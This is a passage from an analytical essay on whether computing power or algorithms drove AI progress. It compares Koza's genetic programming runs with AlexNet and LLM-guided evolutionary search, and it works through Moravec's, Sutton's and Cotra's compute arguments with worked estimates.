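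Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a basic version on the same nine problems, with no shared population. Each copy of the model revised its own draft in response to Lean's error messages. This version solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. The evolutionary system could also call AlphaProof, a separate theorem prover, so the saving can't be credited to the population alone. *The Little Scientist* (2026) likewise reports that every type of system tested on its benchmark, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, scored within the same narrow band.

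*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) reports a comparison in which an ordinary genetic algorithm beat a language model on one measure of quantum error-correcting codes, which protect fragile quantum data. Using the same format for candidates as the model, the genetic algorithm found codes that stored 47% more data in total, with 14,000 evaluations against the model's 213,000. The comparison favors the genetic algorithm, though, because it ignores how many errors each code can withstand, and the genetic algorithm got no feedback on that. The model also invented a useful way of structuring the codes that random edits couldn't have produced. Once someone has a good format and a test that takes little compute, the old methods can still be the faster way to search.

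On balance, the sceptic is closer to the truth about elaborate populations, which seem to save some money but rarely decide the outcome. Feedback matters more, because a model that can read what went wrong gets more information from each attempt than a random search guided only by a score. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on most tests, and the basic proof system relied on Lean's error messages throughout.

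### Where the computing went

The searches themselves are small even by the standards of the 1990s. Independent sampling ran 2,000 programs for at most five minutes each. With one 4 GHz core per program, that is at most 2.4 petacycles, compared with 1.5 for an average successful run on Koza's Parsytec.

Running the language model adds more. The developers of the closed models don't publish their sizes, but GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gives a rough idea. Reading or writing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight. If each new program involves 2,000 tokens, the cost is

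$$2 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}000 = 7 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

| | Computing |
|---|---|
| Koza's longest run | 8.6 × $10^{17}$ clock cycles |
| 1,000 programs from a GPT-3-sized model | 7 × $10^{17}$ operations |
| 1 million programs, as in FunSearch | 7 × $10^{20}$ operations |
| Training GPT-3 | more than $10^{23}$ operations |

A search with 1,000 programs uses about as much computation as Koza's longest run, and training the model took over 100,000 times more. Cycles and operations aren't the same unit, but the gap is too large for the difference to matter.

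Whether to count the computing used to train the language model depends on the question. A mathematician with a problem and $20 can ignore it, because the developer has already paid for it and spreads the cost over every user. Neither FunSearch nor the Zarankiewicz work trained its model on the problem at hand. But anyone asking how much computing it took to make evolutionary search over programs work this well has to include the training.

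Training a language model also differs from evolutionary search because it uses gradients and learns from text and code that people wrote. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program relies on techniques from that human work. It starts from a spiral arrangement, refines it with a standard gradient-based optimiser, and uses simulated annealing to escape dead ends. The evolutionary search selected and combined these parts, but the general techniques were already in textbooks. Giving a system more of that knowledge can help further. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that letting the system look up published research raised its circle-packing score from 2.735 to 2.981, and that it reached the higher score in four generations instead of ten.

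## Does the record count against the claim that computing power was the missing ingredient?

The answer depends on how much one claims for computing power. People who defend the compute thesis usually mean one of three things:

- The strong version says that any general search method will do, once the computer is large enough.
- The middle version says that computing was the limit for methods that make good use of it.
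- The weak version says that cheap computing mattered because it let people try many methods and find the good ones.

Some authors hold more than one of these at once.

### Who holds which version

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made the classic early statement of this claim in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He compared computers with the human visual system. The eye handles about ten images a second, each with about a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that does one simple operation, such as detecting edges. The visual system therefore does about 10,000 operations on whole images every second. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds to do one, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual system. Moravec blamed this gap for much of the field's disappointing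 progress.

Moravec's essay contains both the strong and the weak version of the claim. He wrote that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them, and that "with enough power anything will fly". In the same passage he added that more power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements.

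*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the same month, is in the computer files of John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI laboratory, and is presumably his own. It accepts that the shortest path to AI may well include a million-fold increase in computing. But it says there is no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion-fold increase, and it calls the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false".

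The reply also proposes a test. If only speed was missing, someone should have been able to show a brute-force program that understood a single picture, however slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could process one picture as fully as the brain does in 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. This is a good argument against the strong version of the claim. It counts less against the weak version, because nobody can make much progress on a program when each run takes two days.

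Twenty-two years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) took the more moderate view that the ideas came first and computing power made them work. He noted that AI programs had run at about one million instructions per second (MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. Chess was the exception, since computer companies donated their best machines. Moravec credits its progress to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine.

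The best-known recent statement of the claim, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), is closest to the middle version. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that can use more computing beat methods built on human knowledge. He names two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", search and learning. He doesn't say that computing was sufficient. In speech recognition, he writes, the change came once the computing was available and "a means was found to put it to good use". But genetic programming is a very general search method, so anyone who takes the sentence about search literally should have expected genetic programming to achieve more.

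Some researchers still come to accept the thesis. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes one who spent months at Oxford designing elaborate vision systems by hand, only for a simple system trained with far more computing power to beat them in early 2021. The researcher traces the "Compute Theory of Everything" to Moravec's 1976 essay. The winning system was a learning method, though, so the episode supports the middle version.

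Among people who had the computers, Koza came nearest to the strong version of the claim in 1992, when he wrote that GP could conduct the search for a program in virtually any area of AI. He was more careful by 2010. His paper that year lists promising areas, including those where an approximate solution is acceptable and small improvements are highly prized. Few people would describe the problem of general intelligence that way.

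### Koza's cluster and AlexNet

Moravec's explanation for slow progress does not apply to Koza. Koza's cluster of 1,000 Pentiums ran at about 350,000 MIPS, assuming one instruction per clock cycle, while Moravec estimated that a typical AI program of 1998 ran at 500. At Moravec's rate of a thousand instructions per second for each neuron, the cluster was equal to about 350 million neurons, compared with about 200 million in a rat. However, Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, and finding the program for one could take much more.

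The total computing used is a better comparison. AlexNet, an image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin and convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. Published estimates put its training at about 5 × $10^{17}$ operations, which is easy to check. The network went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. Processing one photograph takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about twice as long again:

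$$1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \times (2 \times 0.7 \times 10^9) \times 3 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{17}$$

Koza's longest genetic programming run, in 2002, used 8.6 × $10^{17}$ clock cycles. That was as much computing as AlexNet used ten years later, and it produced two new designs for industrial controllers.

There are several objections to this comparison, and they are not equally good.

First, a cycle isn't an arithmetic operation. A Pentium II could finish at most about one floating-point operation per cycle, and ordinary programs managed far fewer. If Koza's software averaged one operation every four cycles, the run did about 2 × $10^{17}$ operations, a bit less than half of AlexNet's total. That weakens the comparison but doesn't overturn it, since nobody thinks doubling the length of the controller run would have produced something like AlexNet.

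Simulators took most of Koza's computer time, and a faster test would have allowed more searching. But this doesn't excuse GP, because the simulators were scoring candidates, which a search has to spend its computing on. AlexNet also spent nearly all of its computer time on scoring, by running the network over photographs, but it got more information from each evaluation. It made about 840,000 updates, each adjusting all of its 60 million weights in a calculated direction. Koza's run tested between 250 million and 25 billion controllers, and got little more from each test than a measure of how good the controller was.

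The third objection is the serious one. Designing a controller and recognising photographs are different tasks, with no common scale for comparing them. AlexNet also had 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from, while Koza had a simulator and a specification. GP may have done well at a less impressive task.

The AutoML-Zero experiment by Real and colleagues helps a little here because it used images. At 2.5 GHz each, the 10,000 processes of its five-day main run used about $10^{19}$ cycles, roughly 20 times the figure for AlexNet's training. The best evolved program only had to tell apart two kinds of image, whereas AlexNet sorted full-size photographs into 1,000 categories. This comparison isn't fair either, because Real and colleagues were searching for a learning algorithm from scratch, in a language that could not express convolution, on which AlexNet relied. But the result makes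 it hard to argue that plain evolution would have reached AlexNet's level if someone had simply applied it to photographs.

Training AlexNet on Koza's cluster in 2002 would have taken 16 days at one operation per cycle, or about two months at one operation every four cycles, before counting communication between processors. GP suited the cluster because its processors hardly needed to communicate, but to train AlexNet they would have had to synchronize the weights after each update. Sending 240 megabytes over the 100-megabit Ethernet typical of the time takes about 19 seconds, which adds six months over 840,000 updates.

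Even so, six or eight months on an existing machine isn't out of the question for a result as important as AlexNet's. But ImageNet only appeared in 2009, most of the training tricks AlexNet used were newer than 2002, and few people would have committed a whole cluster to a neural network. Each of these counts against the strong version of the claim, that only computing power was missing. The weak version holds up better, because AlexNet trained in under a week on two gaming graphics cards, which gave its designers time to be wrong several times.

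### Natural evolution's budget

A defender of the strong version can reply that $10^{18}$ operations is a tiny amount. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 report that natural evolution used about $10^{41}$, which is $10^{23}$ times as many as Koza's longest run. She multiplied the combined activity of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, around $10^{25}$ operations a second, by the time since the first neurons appeared, between $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ seconds. Evolution did produce intelligence, so GP's failure with far less computation is little evidence of what evolutionary search could do in the limit.

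This is right, but it doesn't help the historical claim much, because the field was 23 orders of magnitude short of the computing power it needed and nobody was going to supply that much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and even $10^{26}$ is a factor of $10^{15}$ below Cotra's figure.

It also isn't clear that computing power explains natural evolution's success. With the four functions and five terminals from the Fibonacci example, $10^{41}$ evaluations would be enough to test every tree with up to 22 functions, but not every tree with 23. Natural evolution found things a good deal more complicated than a formula with 22 functions, so its method must have been much better than testing every possibility.

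Moravec gave part of the reason in 1976. Finding the best assembly of many parts takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the designer works in stages, and builds small subassemblies first, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages. Suppose a design has 40 parts with ten options for each. Testing every complete design takes $10^{40}$ trials, while ten stages of four parts take

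$$10 \times 10^4 = 100{,}000$$

trials, as long as something can tell a good subassembly from a bad one at every stage. Moravec thought evolution had done this by building amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals in turn. GP starts again from random trees on each problem, and its subroutines last only for one run. So natural evolution's record is an argument for that kind of process, and GP copied only some of it.

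Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in a 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments about AI. However rarely evolution produces intelligence, we would find ourselves on a planet where it did. Suppose evolution uses $10^{41}$ operations on each planet and produces intelligence on one planet in a billion. Observers on the successful planets would conclude that $10^{41}$ operations are enough, but the expected number of operations per success would be $10^{50}$.

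Evidence from other branches of life avoids some of this difficulty, because our existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming intelligent. Moravec emphasized octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was something like a hydra, with only a simple nerve net. But an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. Crows and ravens are another example. These cases suggest that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a nerve net to a fairly intelligent animal. They don't show how likely neurons were to evolve, since octopuses and humans share that origin, or how likely a clever animal is to evolve into one that builds computers.

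Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 to forecasting AI from biological quantities at all. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive from the date when computers could draw 20 watts. The number of operations that evolution used is no more informative unless we know what method will use them. A better method could need far fewer than $10^{41}$ operations, and a poor imitation of evolution far more.

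This seems correct, and it weakens both sides of the argument. One can't infer from Cotra's figure that GP would work with $10^{41}$ operations, or from Koza's run what some other method would have done with $10^{18}$. Cotra's report uses the evolution figure as the most demanding of several anchors, so it doesn't depend on the figure being a good estimate. The figure also counts only the computation done by nervous systems. It leaves out natural evolution's fitness test, which was the weather, food and predators that decided which animals survived. In most of Koza's runs, the fitness test took most of the computation.

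### Too little computing, or the wrong method?

If the size of a failed budget can't settle the question, the thing to look at is how results change as the budget grows. Suppose that a method's error $E$ falls with computing $C$ as

$$E = a\,C^{-b}$$

Many learning systems roughly follow a curve like this over a wide range. The exponent $b$ is the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes, and it determines what a bigger computer is worth. Halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much computing:

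| Slope $b$ | Extra computing needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0.05 | about a million times |

If a method's results are poor but improve at a decent rate as computing increases, it has had too little computing. If they barely improve, the method is wrong for the problem, or at least needs changing before anyone buys more machines. Measuring that rate requires holding the method fixed, which Koza's group never did.

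GP researchers also lacked a suitable metric. Language-model developers have the pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in this loss for Anthropic's models and noted that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A count of human-competitive results is not a comparable measure, because each result is on a different task.

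The partial evidence on how GP's computing needs grow with problem size is discouraging. Koza estimated that the work standard GP needs to solve parity problems grows about twentyfold with each added input. At that rate, the factor of $10^{23}$ in computing between Koza's longest run and natural evolution would allow about 18 more inputs. This extrapolates a long way from a few small problems, and better representations did much better, but it illustrates how little extra computing helps when the work grows this fast.

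More computing can bring large gains even when the amount needed grows exponentially. In chess, with good pruning, each additional half-move of lookahead takes roughly six times as much computing, so the ten-million-fold increase that Moravec described added about nine half-moves. Together with better ideas, those half-moves took programs from the bottom of human play to the top, because each one made the program reliably stronger. By similar arithmetic, 130,660 times as much computing lets a blind search over program trees reach trees with only two or three more functions, and the results usually don't improve.

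A defender of GP could still say that the slope might improve at larger computing budgets, as it does for some methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls an algorithm scale-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, with a small computing budget and helps more as the budget grows. The example, with invented numbers, is a network design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$, so anyone who tested it only at the smaller size would have discarded it.

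*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is a good example of how to test for this. It compares three designs for language models over a range of computing budgets: a modern transformer (the design behind today's systems), a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. To make the comparison fair, the LSTM's settings followed strong practice from before the transformer. An earlier estimate had put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but small experiments had accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. The scaling experiments explained most of the difference. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with computing because its loss fell more steeply, while most of the later improvements gave about the same gain at every size.

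So a slope can differ between methods, and researchers can measure it with small runs before committing to the largest ones. The equivalent test for GP would run one version of the software on one family of problems, at budgets from perhaps $10^{12}$ to $10^{19}$ cycles, alongside a hill climber with the same ingredients. Nobody seems to have done this on anything like Koza's circuits. GP may still improve at some scale beyond those tried so far, but there is no positive evidence that it does.

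A defender might also point out, with some justice, that neural networks looked unimpressive in the 1990s and that a sceptic would have dismissed them on the same grounds. But learning methods in general were already improving well on fixed tasks as computing power grew. Moravec describes how programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters when computers reached 10 MIPS. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones later learned everything from data. Speech recognition went the same way. In each case the task stayed the same while more computing let learning replace handwork. Koza, by contrast, moved from one kind of design problem to another, and people had to supply the ingredients again for each one.

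### Algorithms and computing today

Current work gives a better idea of how much computing and algorithms each contribute, at least for learning methods. The research institute Epoch AI rates language models on a single scale, its *capabilities index*. The best models have improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI combines that trend with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations to reach this year would take a sixth of that next year and less than a two-hundredth in three years.

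Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms an even larger role, writing on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, reports that Kaplan gave reinforcement learning as an example of this progress, and that Anthropic has not published how much each new technique contributed. Kaplan nevertheless called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

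If computing had been the only thing missing, none of this should have happened, because better algorithms would have added little once the machines were large enough. At the same time, the algorithms only pay off on top of an enormous amount of computing. The current rule of thumb for training a language model efficiently is to use about 20 tokens of text for each of its $N$ weights, which takes about $120N^2$ operations. Koza's longest run, counted generously at one operation per cycle, would therefore pay for

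$$N = \sqrt{\frac{8.6 \times 10^{17}}{120}} \approx 85 \text{ million weights}$$

That is smaller than the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write a plausible sentence but not much of a program. Even with the best recipe now known, a researcher in 2002 could have built only a very limited model. The 2026 models took up to a hundred million times as many operations.

It may not be possible to split the credit exactly between algorithms and computing power. If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, part of the gain depends on having both. In Davidson's example, the design is 4 times as efficient at the larger size and 1.1 times as efficient at the smaller, and there's no right answer to how much of the difference is due to the idea.

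Computing also helps people find the algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and that computing without researchers has nothing worth running. A simple model of this takes software progress to be proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

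where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing available for experiments. Doubling the computing alone speeds up progress by about 37%, doubling the labour alone by about 46%, and doubling both doubles it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had credited AI with 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts it under half, on the assumption that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have bought more computing for their experiments. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli says that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

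### How the three versions fare

The record counts against the strong version of the claim. GP is a general search method and had about as much computing power as the training run that made deep learning famous, yet people had to supply the representation and the test every time. Defenders can raise the threshold to $10^{41}$ operations or more, but nobody can test the claim at that scale. With unlimited computing power the claim is trivially true, because one could list all the programs and test them. But then it no longer explains why AI progressed slowly in the 1990s, which it was meant to do.

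The record barely weakens the middle version of the claim, which covers only methods that use computing well. GP wasted most of its evaluations, so that version predicts a poor return on its computing. This reasoning risks circularity, because one can always decide after a method fails that it didn't use computing well. Measuring how fast a method improves with added computing at modest budgets first removes most of that risk, and learning methods would have passed such a test by the late 1990s. Sutton's remark about search needs a qualification. Search scaled in chess and Go because the rules are exact and looking further ahead dependably improves play. Searching through more programs doesn't guarantee better results, and a language model that proposes sensible edits helps mainly by making each attempt more likely to matter.

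For the weak version of the claim, GP is an example of cheap computing going into larger runs. Runs by Koza's group typically took about three and a half days on both the Parsytec and the far faster Pentium cluster, which allows about a hundred runs a year on either machine. The group used the extra power to attempt harder designs. That was reasonable if the aim was to impress engineers, but it left no more runs than before for testing whether another method would have done as well.
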